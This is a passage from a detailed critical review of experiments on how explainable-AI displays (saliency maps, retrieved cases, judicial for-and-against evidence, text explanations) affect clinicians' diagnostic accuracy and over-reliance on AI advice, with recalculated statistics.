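But similar images can have different diagnoses. Another X-ray showed a fracture that is hard to see without a CT or MRI scan, and the most similar past images had no fracture. For an X-ray of an unbroken spine, the closest match did have a fracture, and a clinician who followed that match might have ordered an unnecessary scan.

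The participants were ten orthopaedic spine specialists and six residents. After seeing the three past cases, they changed 16 of their 288 diagnoses.

| | Right after seeing the past cases | Wrong after seeing the past cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 222 | 5 |
| **Wrong at first** | 11 | 50 |

Accuracy rose from 78.8% (227 of 288 diagnoses) to 80.9% (233 of 288). The clinicians corrected 11 mistakes and made five new ones, so they made six fewer overall, or one fewer for every 48 diagnoses. This is close to the 50 that Cabitza and colleagues report.

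The gain could easily be due to chance. If the past cases had no effect on accuracy, each changed answer would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The 16 changes would then split at least as unevenly as 11 to five about 21% of the time (exact paired test, *p* = 0.21). Cabitza and colleagues report a *p* of 0.53 from a test that treats the answers before and after as unrelated. The paired test suits the data better, but neither result is significant.

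Even the 21% is probably too favourable, because the coin-toss calculation treats the 16 changes as independent. They came from only 16 people and 18 X-rays, so one persuasive past case could have changed several clinicians' minds about the same X-ray, and one indecisive clinician could have made several of the changes.

The paper also reports a significant benefit on a measure called technology impact, an odds ratio that compares right answers with and without support. The counts in the table don't show a significant benefit. They give an odds ratio of 1.14, and the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.76 to 1.71, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

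The clinicians improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Sensitivity rose from 90.3% to 91.0% and specificity from 67.4% to 70.8%. These percentages fit a set of nine X-rays with fractures and nine without, in which the 16 clinicians together found one more fracture and raised five fewer false alarms. Cabitza and colleagues consider a missed fracture much more serious than a false alarm, because the patient may go untreated, while further tests will usually correct a false alarm.

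### One mistake avoided in every six diagnoses?

Cabitza and colleagues make a much stronger claim about the specialists, saying that the software helped them avoid one mistake in every six diagnoses. The ten specialists made 180 diagnoses, so this would mean about 30 mistakes avoided, but all 16 participants together corrected only 11. Even if the specialists had made all 11 corrections and no new mistakes, the rate would be one in 16.

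The paper gives enough detail to work out the real figure. Specialists changed 5.6% of their diagnoses for the better and 1.1% for the worse, while residents changed 0.9% for the better and 2.8% for the worse. (The paper prints the residents' 0.9% as 9%, but only 0.9% fits the total of 11 corrections.)

| | Diagnoses | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialists** | 180 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
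| **Residents** | 108 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| **All participants** | 288 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

The specialists therefore avoided one mistake in about 22 diagnoses. The figure of six comes from a formula for what the researchers call the Number of Decisions Needed:

NDN = 1 / (2Φ(*d*/√2) − 1).

In this formula, *d* is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. For the specialists, *d* was 0.3, so Φ(0.3/√2) is about 0.584 and the NDN is 1/0.168, or about 6.

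The arithmetic is correct, but the unit seems to be wrong. Φ(*d*/√2) is the probability that a randomly chosen score with support is higher than a randomly chosen score without it. The effect size of 0.3 appears to compare specialists' accuracy scores, each summarising 18 diagnoses. The formula then gives a number of comparisons between scores, which is a poor guide to how many diagnoses a specialist has to make before the software prevents a mistake.

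The corrected figure is still the most promising result in the experiment. With ten corrections and two new mistakes, the coin-toss test gives a *p* of about 0.04. Six of the ten specialists improved, so the gain didn't come from one person. But the result is for one of two subgroups and has the same problem of repeated readers and images. Adjusting for testing two subgroups would raise *p* to about 0.08.

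No resident improved. The residents had started out more accurate, at 83% against the specialists' 76%, and spent about four minutes longer on the task. The researchers suspect that the residents tried harder, since they were informally competing with each other. Because they started out more accurate, the residents had fewer mistakes to correct, but they corrected a smaller share, one of 18 compared with ten of 43 for the specialists.

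### Did two matching cases entrench the first answer?

The display shows two past cases that match the clinician's first answer and one that doesn't, even when that answer is wrong. If a clinician overlooks a fracture, the software shows two past X-rays without a fracture and one with a fracture, and the clinician could easily take the two-to-one split as evidence that there is no fracture.

An ordinary similarity search would return the three closest X-rays, whatever their diagnoses. If two of them had no fracture, that would be some evidence that the new X-ray had none either. In the pro-hoc display, the clinician's own answer determines in advance how many X-rays have each diagnosis, so the count is not evidence. The clinician has to ignore it and judge only how closely each image matches.

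The participants stuck to 50 of their 61 wrong answers, and their confidence rose in 66% of the cases in which it changed. This could reflect entrenchment, but it would also be expected if most mistakes were hard to see. Greater confidence is also reasonable when the answer is right, as it was nearly four times out of five. It would be more worrying if participants had become more confident in the mistakes they kept, but Cabitza and colleagues do not report confidence separately for these.

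A simple experiment could settle the question. Half the clinicians would see two cases supporting their own answer and one against it, and the other half would see one of each. If the second group corrected more of their mistakes, the extra supporting case would explain the difference.

### The Judicial protocol

The Judicial protocol also gives no verdict, but it shows evidence for both diagnoses from the X-ray itself. In Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), *From Oracular to Judicial*, clinicians saw two saliency maps of the same X-ray, one supporting "fracture" and the other "no fracture", and decided between them as a judge would.

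Pe, Famiglini and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, explain how software can produce such maps. They worked with 630 images cropped from the X-rays of 151 patients at one hospital in Milan. Their simplest method uses a neural network with two outputs, a score for "fracture" and a score for "no fracture". Inside the network, each feature that it has learned to detect has a grid showing how strongly the feature appears in each part of the image. The software calculates how much a score would change if each number in a grid changed, multiplies this by the number itself and adds up the results for all the features:

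map for diagnosis *c* = Σ (∂*s*_c / ∂*A*_k) × *A*_k,

where *s*_c is the score for the diagnosis and *A*_k is the grid for feature *k*. Doing this once for each score produces two maps, which highlighted different areas of the image.

Another method used separate networks for the two diagnoses. One specialised in finding fractures, and it found every fracture in the validation images but correctly classified only 52% of the X-rays without one. The other specialised in recognising unbroken spines. A third method trained additional networks to draw the maps from features of the X-ray.

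Pe and colleagues checked the maps by asking four radiologists to outline the fracture in each of 27 X-rays. The maps from the third method overlapped most with the radiologists' outlines. The researchers could make this comparison only for the "fracture" maps, because an unbroken spine has no fracture to outline. It also isn't obvious what a good "no fracture" map would look like, since the absence of a fracture is a fact about the whole spine rather than one part of it. A clinician who sees a highlighted patch of normal bone has to guess why it counted as evidence against a fracture.

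The maps may also reveal the answer that the protocol is supposed to withhold. In one version of Pe and colleagues' maps, the highlighted area was larger when the network was more confident. If the clinicians in the Judicial experiment saw such maps, they could have compared the two areas and worked out which diagnosis the AI rated more likely. The network was right about 77% of the test images, so that diagnosis would often have been wrong.

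### What the Judicial experiment found

Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists who specialise in bones and joints took part in the experiment. The researchers chose 18 X-rays for their difficulty. The participants diagnosed each X-ray alone, then saw the two maps and could revise their answer.

Fregosi's *How to Explain in XAI?* reports that accuracy with the maps was "not inferior" to accuracy without them, meaning the researchers could rule out a loss larger than a limit they considered acceptable. The paper doesn't give the limit, so the result is hard to interpret. It made sense to check for a loss first, since two conflicting maps could have confused people.

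In the main positive result, experienced clinicians became significantly more accurate on complex cases (*p* = 0.045). Less experienced clinicians did not become significantly more accurate, and the researchers suggest that comparing two explanations may have taken them too much mental effort. Confidence also rose, especially on complex cases (*p* = 0.034).

The result for experienced clinicians is weak evidence. The study had two levels of experience and two levels of difficulty, so an improvement could have appeared in any of four combinations. Correcting for even two comparisons would raise *p* from 0.045 to 0.09, unless the researchers had already corrected for them. Fregosi's summary also gives an effect size of 0.99 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.47. An interval that far from zero would normally go with a *p* well below 0.001, so the interval and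 the *p* of 0.045 probably come from different calculations. Fregosi also describes the improvement among experienced clinicians without limiting it to complex cases.

Cabitza and colleagues also report "an overall accuracy increase of 0.24", which is more likely to be an effect size in standard deviations than a gain of 24 percentage points. A gain of 24 points would mean about 69 more correct answers out of 288, and it should have shown up well beyond the experienced clinicians. In the earlier experiment that the researchers used to set the accuracy for reflective XAI, readers' scores had a standard deviation of seven percentage points. If scores varied as much here, 0.24 would be a gain of about 1.7 points, or five more correct answers, which is close to the net gain of six with pro-hoc explanations.

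The usefulness figure needs a similar adjustment. Fregosi writes that 57% of participants rated the maps positively, significantly more than half (*p* = 0.015). But 57% of the 16 participants is nine people, which is far from statistically significant. If 165 of 288 ratings were positive, that would also be 57%, and it would give almost exactly the reported *p*. So the figure almost certainly counts ratings of individual cases, and a few enthusiastic clinicians could have supplied many of the positive ones.

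### One system or two

In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe two written versions of the protocol. In the Alternative version, one system presents two diagnoses and argues for each. For the 64-year-old man with the spot in his lung, it might argue for cancer and then for a tuberculosis scar. In the Antagonist version, two separate systems argue for one diagnosis each, so one might argue for cancer and the other for a scar.

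Fregosi expects this difference in presentation to matter even though the arguments are similar. Clinicians may see two disagreeing systems as they would two disagreeing experts, but may think a single system that gives opposing arguments is unreliable.

In both versions, the arguments are meant to persuade and, as Fregosi acknowledges, need not be factual. This is a weakness. Evidence on both sides helps someone decide because the evidence for the right diagnosis tends to be better. If the software argues equally well for either diagnosis, the strength of an argument no longer indicates which one is right. A clinician can still check claims against the patient's records and images, but then the benefit comes from the checking, and a plain list of findings might serve just as well.

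The planned experiment compares both versions with ordinary AI advice. Fregosi hoped to recruit at least 50 clinicians and medical students to diagnose ten written cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For the first five cases, a simulated AI recommends one diagnosis and explains it. For the other five, participants see arguments for two diagnoses, from either one system or two. Participants choose between two possible answers in every case.

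Fregosi expects people to be more accurate with ordinary advice, and the set-up makes this likely. The simulated AI is right in four of the first five cases, so someone who always follows its advice will score 80% on them. With for-and-against evidence, someone who can't tell which argument is better will score about 50%. The AI also makes only one mistake per participant, so any measure of overreliance depends on how each person responds to a single case.

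The fixed order is another problem, because participants may do better on the last five cases from practice or worse from fatigue. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying the order in future. They were still collecting data when they described the experiment in 2025. Since the cases consist of symptoms, history and laboratory results, the findings will apply more to diagnosis in general than to reading images.

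### Comparing the three designs

| | Reflective XAI | Pro-hoc explanations | Judicial protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the clinician sees** | AI advice, then a similar case the AI got right and one it got wrong | Two similar cases that match the clinician's answer and one that doesn't | Saliency maps for both diagnoses |
| **AI's own diagnosis** | Shown | None given | Withheld |
| **Participants** | 16 orthopaedists | 16 orthopaedists | 8 spine surgeons, 8 radiologists |
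| **Change in accuracy** | Slight fall, not significant | Up 2.1 percentage points, not significant | No unacceptable loss; gain for experienced clinicians on complex cases |
| **Who found it more useful** | Experienced clinicians | Residents | No significant difference |

Experienced clinicians corrected more mistakes with pro-hoc explanations and probably with the Judicial maps, but with reflective XAI they made a disproportionate share of the harmful changes. Perhaps experienced clinicians are more willing to reconsider, so the effect depends on whether the new material points them towards the right answer. Comparing X-rays may also require training, in which case these designs would help beginners least. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong advice misled beginners most.

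Clinicians' opinions were a poor indicator of whether a design had helped them. Experienced users of reflective XAI rated it more highly than their colleagues did, even though it led some of them to make mistakes. Residents rated the pro-hoc cases more highly than specialists did, but no resident became more accurate. A hospital that chose between these designs by asking clinicians which they found useful could easily choose the wrong one.

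Radiologists filled only eight of the 48 places in the three experiments. Orthopaedists routinely read spinal X-rays, so the results are relevant to image reading, but orthopaedists usually also examine the patient and decide on treatment. A radiologist may read a long series of images of different body parts and has to notice abnormalities that nobody asked about. None of the experiments tested this, because all participants knew they were looking for one kind of injury.

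The experiments are also not fully independent. The pro-hoc experiment reused the 18 X-rays from the reflective XAI experiment, and some orthopaedists may have taken part in both. The Judicial experiment may also have used the same images, though its eight radiologists were new. An unusual X-ray in this small set, such as one showing a fracture that closely resembles a healthy spine, could have affected more than one result.

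The most serious gap is the lack of a control group that looked again without seeing anything new. In all three experiments, participants gave an answer, saw the new material and answered again. People sometimes notice a mistake when they return to an image, and those who know they will get a second chance may take less care over their first answer. The 11 corrections in the pro-hoc experiment could have come from the past cases, from the second look or from both.

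The experiments also had no group that received only ordinary AI advice throughout, so they can't show that evidence on both sides reduces overreliance compared with a standard system. The pro-hoc experiment provided no AI diagnosis to follow, so overreliance in the usual sense was impossible. Cabitza and colleagues still describe the changes from right to wrong answers as a form of automation bias, presumably because the software's choice of cases misled people.

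A better experiment would randomly assign clinicians to take a second look with no help, with evidence on both sides, or with ordinary AI advice. It would need many more people. Cabitza and colleagues estimate that confirming the overall gain from pro-hoc explanations would take about 6,000 decisions, or 333 clinicians reading 18 X-rays each. Their estimate seems to treat the answers before and after the explanations as unrelated. A paired analysis would need only about 1,000 decisions, or 56 clinicians, if people changed their answers as often as they did in this study. That figure doesn't account for repeated readers and images, and comparing several groups would take still more clinicians.

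### The case for friction without better accuracy

Cabitza and colleagues argue that a system shouldn't be judged only on how many correct answers it produces today. Clinicians who receive a ready-made diagnosis every day may gradually lose the ability to make one themselves, or may stop feeling responsible for it. They therefore consider a design that keeps clinicians thinking worthwhile even if it leaves accuracy unchanged, because it may prevent harm later.

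The argument is reasonable, but it depends on two claims that the experiments didn't test. The first is that ordinary AI advice weakens clinicians' skills. Cabitza and colleagues say this conjecture still needs strong empirical confirmation, and they propose treating it as true until someone shows otherwise. The second is that friction prevents the loss. They conclude that pro-hoc explanations carry one of the smallest risks of deskilling among frictional designs, because clinicians still have to interpret the images. They infer this from how the design works, since each participant read only 18 X-rays and none took a later test without the software.

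Withholding accurate AI advice to protect clinicians' skills would mean missing some diagnoses now for a benefit that nobody has measured. In the MASAI screening trial, radiologists with ordinary AI support found a larger share of cancers than those without it. The case for friction is stronger where the AI is no better than the clinician, as seems to have been true for these X-rays.

Buçinca and colleagues measured skill by comparing people's unaided decisions before and after they used AI, and the same procedure would work in radiology. Residents could read one set of X-rays alone, use pro-hoc explanations or ordinary advice for several months, and then read a new set alone. Buçinca and colleagues found that skill improved after contrastive explanations, which gives some reason for hope. However, those explanations showed people why one option was better, while clinicians using the pro-hoc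 display have to work out the difference between the cases themselves.

Agency, the feeling that a decision is one's own, is harder to measure, and none of the three X-ray experiments reports measuring it. For the planned Judicial experiment, Fregosi and colleagues wrote a questionnaire with 22 statements, which participants rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Nine concern influence, or how far the system steered the user. Seven concern ownership, such as whether the user felt in control throughout, and six concern responsibility, such as whether the user would be prepared to defend the decision.

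Some of the statements may measure the wrong thing. Participants who agree that the system made them question their own judgment score higher on influence, which counts as a threat to agency. But frictional AI is meant to make clinicians do this. Participants also score higher on ownership if they agree that they would have reached essentially the same decisions without the system. A clinician whom the system had saved from a serious mistake would have to disagree, and so would seem to have less agency than one it hadn't helped at all. One statement about responsibility is about whether the user is legally or financially liable, which depends more on the law than on how the system presents its evidence.

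The researchers also give the questionnaire after each half of the experiment, and they recognise that asking people about responsibility may make them feel more responsible. Even with a perfect questionnaire, feeling in control doesn't guarantee that someone has thought independently, because people can feel that a decision is entirely their own after a persuasive argument has changed their mind.

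Cabitza has since moved partly away from withholding information about the AI's certainty. *Never tell me the odds* (2024) argues for systems that give clinicians neither answers nor probabilities. In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) recommend calibrated confidence scores, relevant reference cases, and warnings when a case is unlike those the AI learned from. If the scores are calibrated, the AI is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence.

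Fregosi describes an experiment in which calibrated confidence scores made people more accurate and less likely to follow wrong advice or reject right advice. Misleading scores had the opposite effect. A calibrated score changes with the AI's chance of being right, unlike the fixed pair of cases in reflective XAI, so it gives clinicians a reason to trust some advice less than other advice. But it doesn't help them work out what is wrong with the patient, which is what evidence for and against a diagnosis is meant to do.

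## Experiments with explanations that support only the AI's answer

Miller objected that explanations usually support only the AI's answer. Software that labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" might colour part of the lung, write a sentence about a shadow there, or show X-rays of other patients who had pneumonia. None of the three spinal X-ray experiments had a group that received only this kind of help throughout. Other researchers have tested such explanations on more than 500 clinicians and medical students, and their results are the closest thing to a comparison for designs that show evidence for and against an answer.

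### How software explains its own answer

Most of the saliency maps in these experiments come from a method known as Grad-CAM. Like the method behind the Judicial maps, it starts from a neural network's grids of learned features. It works out how much each feature as a whole influences the score for the AI's diagnosis, then adds up the grids with those influences as weights:

*α*_k = average of ∂*s*_c / ∂*A*_k over the grid,

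map for diagnosis *c* = max(0, Σ *α*_k × *A*_k).

As before, *s*_c is the score for the diagnosis and *A*_k is the grid for feature *k*. The last step replaces negative values with zero. These values mark areas that lower the score, so the standard map leaves out the parts of the image that count against the AI's answer.

The maps are also coarse. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used a network whose grids are only seven cells by seven. On an adult chest X-ray, each cell is five or six centimetres wide. The software smooths the cells into a cloud of colour, which can make it seem that the AI has located something precisely.

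In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and Aktas cite a test on mammograms in which the most intense point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the lesion only 41% of the time. They also distinguish plausible explanations, which match what a radiologist would expect, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. In a well-known test, Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced what networks had learned with random numbers, and several saliency methods still produced similar maps. Those maps apparently followed edges and textures in the image, which don't depend on what the network has learned.

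A faithful map can show that the AI based its answer on the wrong feature. Some networks for spotting a collapsed lung have learned to recognise the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. If the map highlights the drain, the radiologist knows to discount the answer.

Text explanations also start from the answer. In the network that Kayser and colleagues used, one part chooses a finding, such as pneumonia, and another part then writes a sentence based on that finding and the image. The researchers trained the network on sentences from real radiology reports, so it writes like a radiologist and includes details such as the size and location of a shadow. If the finding is wrong, the network still writes a similar sentence to support it. Large language models can produce longer chains of reasoning, but these may also be rationalisations that don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

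Retrieved examples are the simplest of these explanations to produce. The software takes the AI's label and looks up images that doctors have given the same label. Even genuine examples of pneumonia don't show that the current patient has it. If the software picks them by label alone, it could show the same X-rays whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. The clinician can learn from them only by comparing them with the patient's X-ray.

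### Examples and boxes on chest X-rays

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested whether clinicians make that comparison well. Sixty-nine physicians, including 25 radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, choosing from 14 possible answers. They had no help with three of the X-rays. For the other nine, they saw the AI's label either alone, with a saliency map, or with four X-rays in which other physicians had confirmed the same diagnosis. The researchers call this last method 2-factor retrieval because the AI has to find suitable examples and the physician has to recognise the likeness. They chose the X-rays so that the AI, an image classifier from 2017, was right on two-thirds of them.

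| | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Average over all X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label and four examples** | 69% | 27% | 55% |
| **Label and saliency map** | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| **Label alone** | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| **No AI** | 45% | 24% | 38% |

(The last column is a weighted average of the other two. Solomon and colleagues give 70% as the overall accuracy with examples, but that is the figure for correct advice.)

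Most of the improvement came from the label. On X-rays the AI got right, accuracy was 19 points higher with the label than without AI, and adding the examples raised it another five points. There were roughly 138 of these diagnoses per display, so five points is about seven diagnoses. The 95% confidence intervals were 57% to 81% with examples and 51% to 76% with the label alone, so they overlap heavily.

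When the AI was wrong, physicians were right 27% of the time with or without the examples. They did no better on these X-rays without AI, probably because the X-rays were harder. Solomon and colleagues conclude that physicians rely on their own expertise when the AI fails, although elsewhere in the paper they conclude that physicians trust AI too much.

We can't tell which is true from accuracy alone. A physician who would have mistaken a collapsed lung for pneumonia without the AI might have switched to the AI's wrong answer, such as a mass, and would be counted as wrong both times. With 14 possible answers, there are many ways for this to happen. To measure overreliance, the researchers would need to compare how often physicians gave the AI's particular wrong answer with and without seeing it.

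The examples were also a weak check on the AI's answer because they all showed the diagnosis the AI had given. If the AI labels an enlarged heart as fluid around the lung, the physician sees four X-rays with fluid and none with an enlarged heart. Cabitza's pro-hoc display had problems too, but it always included one case with the other diagnosis.

The results for radiologists look more promising. With correct advice, they were right about 65% of the time with examples, 60% with the label alone and 50% with a saliency map. But each figure is based on only about 50 diagnoses, so the widest gap is seven or eight answers. Solomon and colleagues also stress that examples doubled accuracy, from about 15% to 30%, when physicians had little confidence in their diagnosis. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the display could have affected which diagnoses fell into that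 group.

A larger experiment from Johns Hopkins University, published in *Radiology* in November 2024, tested whether it is better to mark the image or to show an example. In it, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most still in training, each read eight chest X-rays. They looked at each X-ray, then saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and could accept, edit or reject it. One group saw boxes around the suspicious area (a local explanation). The other saw a typical X-ray of the condition the AI had diagnosed next to the patient's X-ray (a global explanation). The AI was right on six of the eight X-rays.

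With correct advice, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with example images. With wrong advice, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with example images, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One of the X-rays showed a broken rib. When the AI correctly reported it, 64% of physicians diagnosed it correctly with a box but only 46% with an example image. The example image came from another patient, so it didn't show which of this patient's 24 ribs to look at.

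Physicians also spent less time on the advice when it came with boxes, about 19 seconds compared with 23. The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure of "simple trust", their term for reliance without verification. It was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong. Quick agreement isn't necessarily careless, since a box can speed up checking, as the highlighted path did in the largest mazes. But physicians agreed with wrong advice no less readily when it came with boxes, which suggests they weren't using the boxes to check more effectively.

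The effect of the boxes also depended on the AI's stated confidence. They helped non-radiologists only when it was high, and radiologists only when it was low. The researchers suggest that high-confidence boxes easily swayed non-radiologists, while radiologists distrusted low-confidence advice that came with an example image. However, the researchers also drew tighter boxes and picked more typical examples for high-confidence advice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the stated confidence from that of the box or example image.

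If we take the averages at face value, boxes gained 7.5 percentage points over example images when the AI was right and lost 2.5 when it was wrong. Boxes then come out ahead unless the AI is wrong more than 75% of the time. The counts are also compatible with a loss of about 11 points, which would lower the threshold to about 41%, still far above the error rate of any software a hospital would want to buy. So a display that makes people readier to accept advice can raise average accuracy without helping anyone catch a mistake. (This treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they aren't.)

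Neither group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether example images were better than no explanation. Susanne Gaube and colleagues had earlier tested annotations on chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, internal and emergency medicine physicians read the X-rays significantly better after receiving annotated advice, while radiologists improved only slightly.

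### Text can be more persuasive than pictures

Sánchez describes a plausible concern that generative AI might make automation bias worse, because fluent language can convey more confidence than the output deserves. The studies in the review had not tested this directly.

Kayser and colleagues tested something close to this on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the AI named one finding, and the participant decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The AI's answer came with no explanation for 20 X-rays, a saliency map for 20, text for 20 and both for 20. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three expert radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was on a scale from 1 to 7.

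Across all the X-rays, accuracy was about the same with every display. But when the AI was wrong, participants were less accurate with text alone than with a saliency map (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 points). When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, they were more accurate with text alone than with a saliency map (by 6.6 points) or with both (by 5.7 points). Participants agreed with the AI more often when they read a text, which helped them when the AI was right but hurt them when it was wrong.

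The most worrying cases were wrong findings with good explanations. Participants agreed with wrong findings about 10 points more often when they read a factually sound text explanation than when they had no explanation. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and the radiologists still rated the explanations highly.

An explanation can be accurate and still support the wrong diagnosis, because the same finding can occur in several diseases. For example, the AI may diagnose bleeding and correctly point out a hazy patch in the lung. If such patches are as common in pneumonia as in bleeding, the patch doesn't help the radiologist choose between them (its weight of evidence is zero). But an explanation that mentions the patch only in connection with bleeding makes it look like a reason to believe the AI. Listing the patch under both diagnoses would make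 it obvious that it favors neither. This is probably the best argument in these experiments for showing evidence both for and against the AI's answer.

Participants could also take a poor explanation as a sign that the advice was wrong. When good explanations came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with text and a saliency map together than with no explanation. When the explanation's quality was misleading, saliency maps made participants 4.9 points less accurate than no explanation. Clinicians can't know in advance which kind of case they have, so a hospital shouldn't expect to gain 6.3 points. But Kayser and colleagues deliberately included a wide range of good and poor explanations, and the balance of gains and losses might be better in ordinary use.

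Participants still preferred explanations that included text. About 39% ranked text alone first and 40% ranked text with a saliency map first, compared with 7% for the saliency map alone. They also judged the AI with saliency maps about 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were equally accurate by design. As with the spinal X-rays, asking users for their preference would have been a poor way to choose a display.

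An experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 tested how text from a large language model affects people diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the participants were 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians, who had to distinguish conditions such as atopic dermatitis and Lyme disease. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation, such as text or images of similar skin conditions.

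Text explanations had the largest effect on the public's accuracy, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that text improved accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the prediction alone or example images did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with text and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. Participants often became more confident after reading the text, even when the AI was wrong. They also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT IMES's summary, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Vague text may be persuasive because it contains little that a reader could check against the photograph.

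Physicians were harder to mislead. Text gave them no clear benefit, as their accuracy rose by 17.7% with text and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. Text did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. MIT IMES reports that wrong advice did not mislead clinicians. However, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead researcher's department, reports that the persuasive effect fell sharply with clinical training but did not disappear.

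This finding doesn't quite fit with the chest X-ray results, in which text misled people with medical training. Many of Kayser's participants may have had less experience than the primary care physicians, and Kayser's text explanations imitated radiology reports, which doctors are used to believing. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered.

### Did heatmaps halve the errors on mammograms?

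After the skin experiment, the researchers suggested that users should commit to a hypothesis before seeing AI output, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Another 2026 paper, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, tested both that order and the effect of heatmaps. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times between March and June 2024, first alone, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. At least a month passed between sessions.

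The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's BI-RADS-like categories by one step, making them wrong but still believable. Six radiologists each read the 60 altered mammograms, giving 360 readings in each session with AI. They saw the AI's advice before giving their own reading in half of these cases and afterwards in the other half. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the share of readings in which the wrong advice misled them.

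| | AI advice alone | AI advice with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice first** | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| **Own reading first** | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Giving their own reading first barely protected the radiologists. The difference was four readings out of 180 without heatmaps and one with them. The researchers still recommend an unaided first reading. This experiment gives little support for that, though it may be sensible for other reasons.

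The effect of heatmaps is much larger, the best result for one-sided explanations in any of these experiments. It contradicts Solomon and colleagues' finding that saliency maps didn't help physicians when the AI was wrong. The way the errors were created may explain the difference. In the heatmap experiment, the researchers changed the category by hand, and AuntMinnieEurope's account doesn't mention any change to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps still showed what the network had found, they could have contradicted the false category. For example, a bright spot over a lump would look odd next to a category that suggested nothing was wrong. When the network itself makes the mistake, as in Solomon's experiment, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation as the advice and is less likely to reveal the problem.

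Another problem is that the heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had already worked with the AI once. They may have remembered difficult images or learned that the advice was unreliable. Half the radiologists should have seen the heatmaps in the second session and the plain advice in the third.

The reported odds ratio is also hard to reconcile with the counts in the table. AuntMinnieEurope reports that heatmaps reduced the odds of following wrong advice when the advice came first, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). The counts give a ratio of 0.38 and, by the standard formula, a confidence interval about twice as wide on the logarithmic scale. Adjusting for differences between readers and images wouldn't normally move the ratio so much closer to 1 and also make it so much more precise.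 The adjusted ratio may come from a different set of readings.

The heatmaps seemed to help the least experienced readers most. In the advice-first readings, they got 41.7% wrong without heatmaps and 20.0% wrong with them. Only two radiologists were at each level of experience, so this could just reflect how those two people worked. As in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which also offered heatmaps, experience reduced the influence of wrong advice but didn't remove it.

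### Reflection through training

A designer could also try to make radiologists reflect before they start using the software, instead of adding something to every case. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 20 participants from seven Dutch hospitals, nearly all radiologists or radiology residents. The software looked for nodules, small spots that may be early cancers, on lung CT scans.

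All participants took a tutorial with three scans that illustrated an obvious cancer, false alarms and missed nodules. Ten participants received only this tutorial, which the researchers call informative training. The other ten also answered four questions about what the software could do and received feedback on their answers, which the researchers call reflective training.

Participants then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the AI's advice. Half saw only the marked nodules, a benign or malignant label for each, and the AI's confidence. The other half also saw a list of each nodule's features, such as its size and whether its edge was smooth.

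Both kinds of training improved understanding of the software, raising the average score on an 11-question test from 5.7 to 8.6, with no significant difference between the groups. Reflective training also made no significant difference to trust or to how often radiologists changed their assessments. The two tutorials differed by only four questions, and the researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference as large as 30% against 10% in how often people used the advice, so the experiment could have missed a smaller benefit. Everyone took a tutorial, so the experiment can't show whether training affects reliance at all.

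Trust in the AI fell significantly among radiologists who saw the list of features but not among those who didn't, which the researchers hadn't expected. Some who saw it had noticed that the AI gave different cancer predictions for nodules with the same listed features. Participants believed that the AI had produced the lists, but two expert radiologists had written them. The lists therefore didn't explain the AI's reasoning, though they did give participants something to check its predictions against. Ewals and colleagues treat the loss of trust as a possible harm. It may have been justified, though, because even when the AI labelled a nodule malignant with high confidence, the nodule was malignant only 38% of the time.

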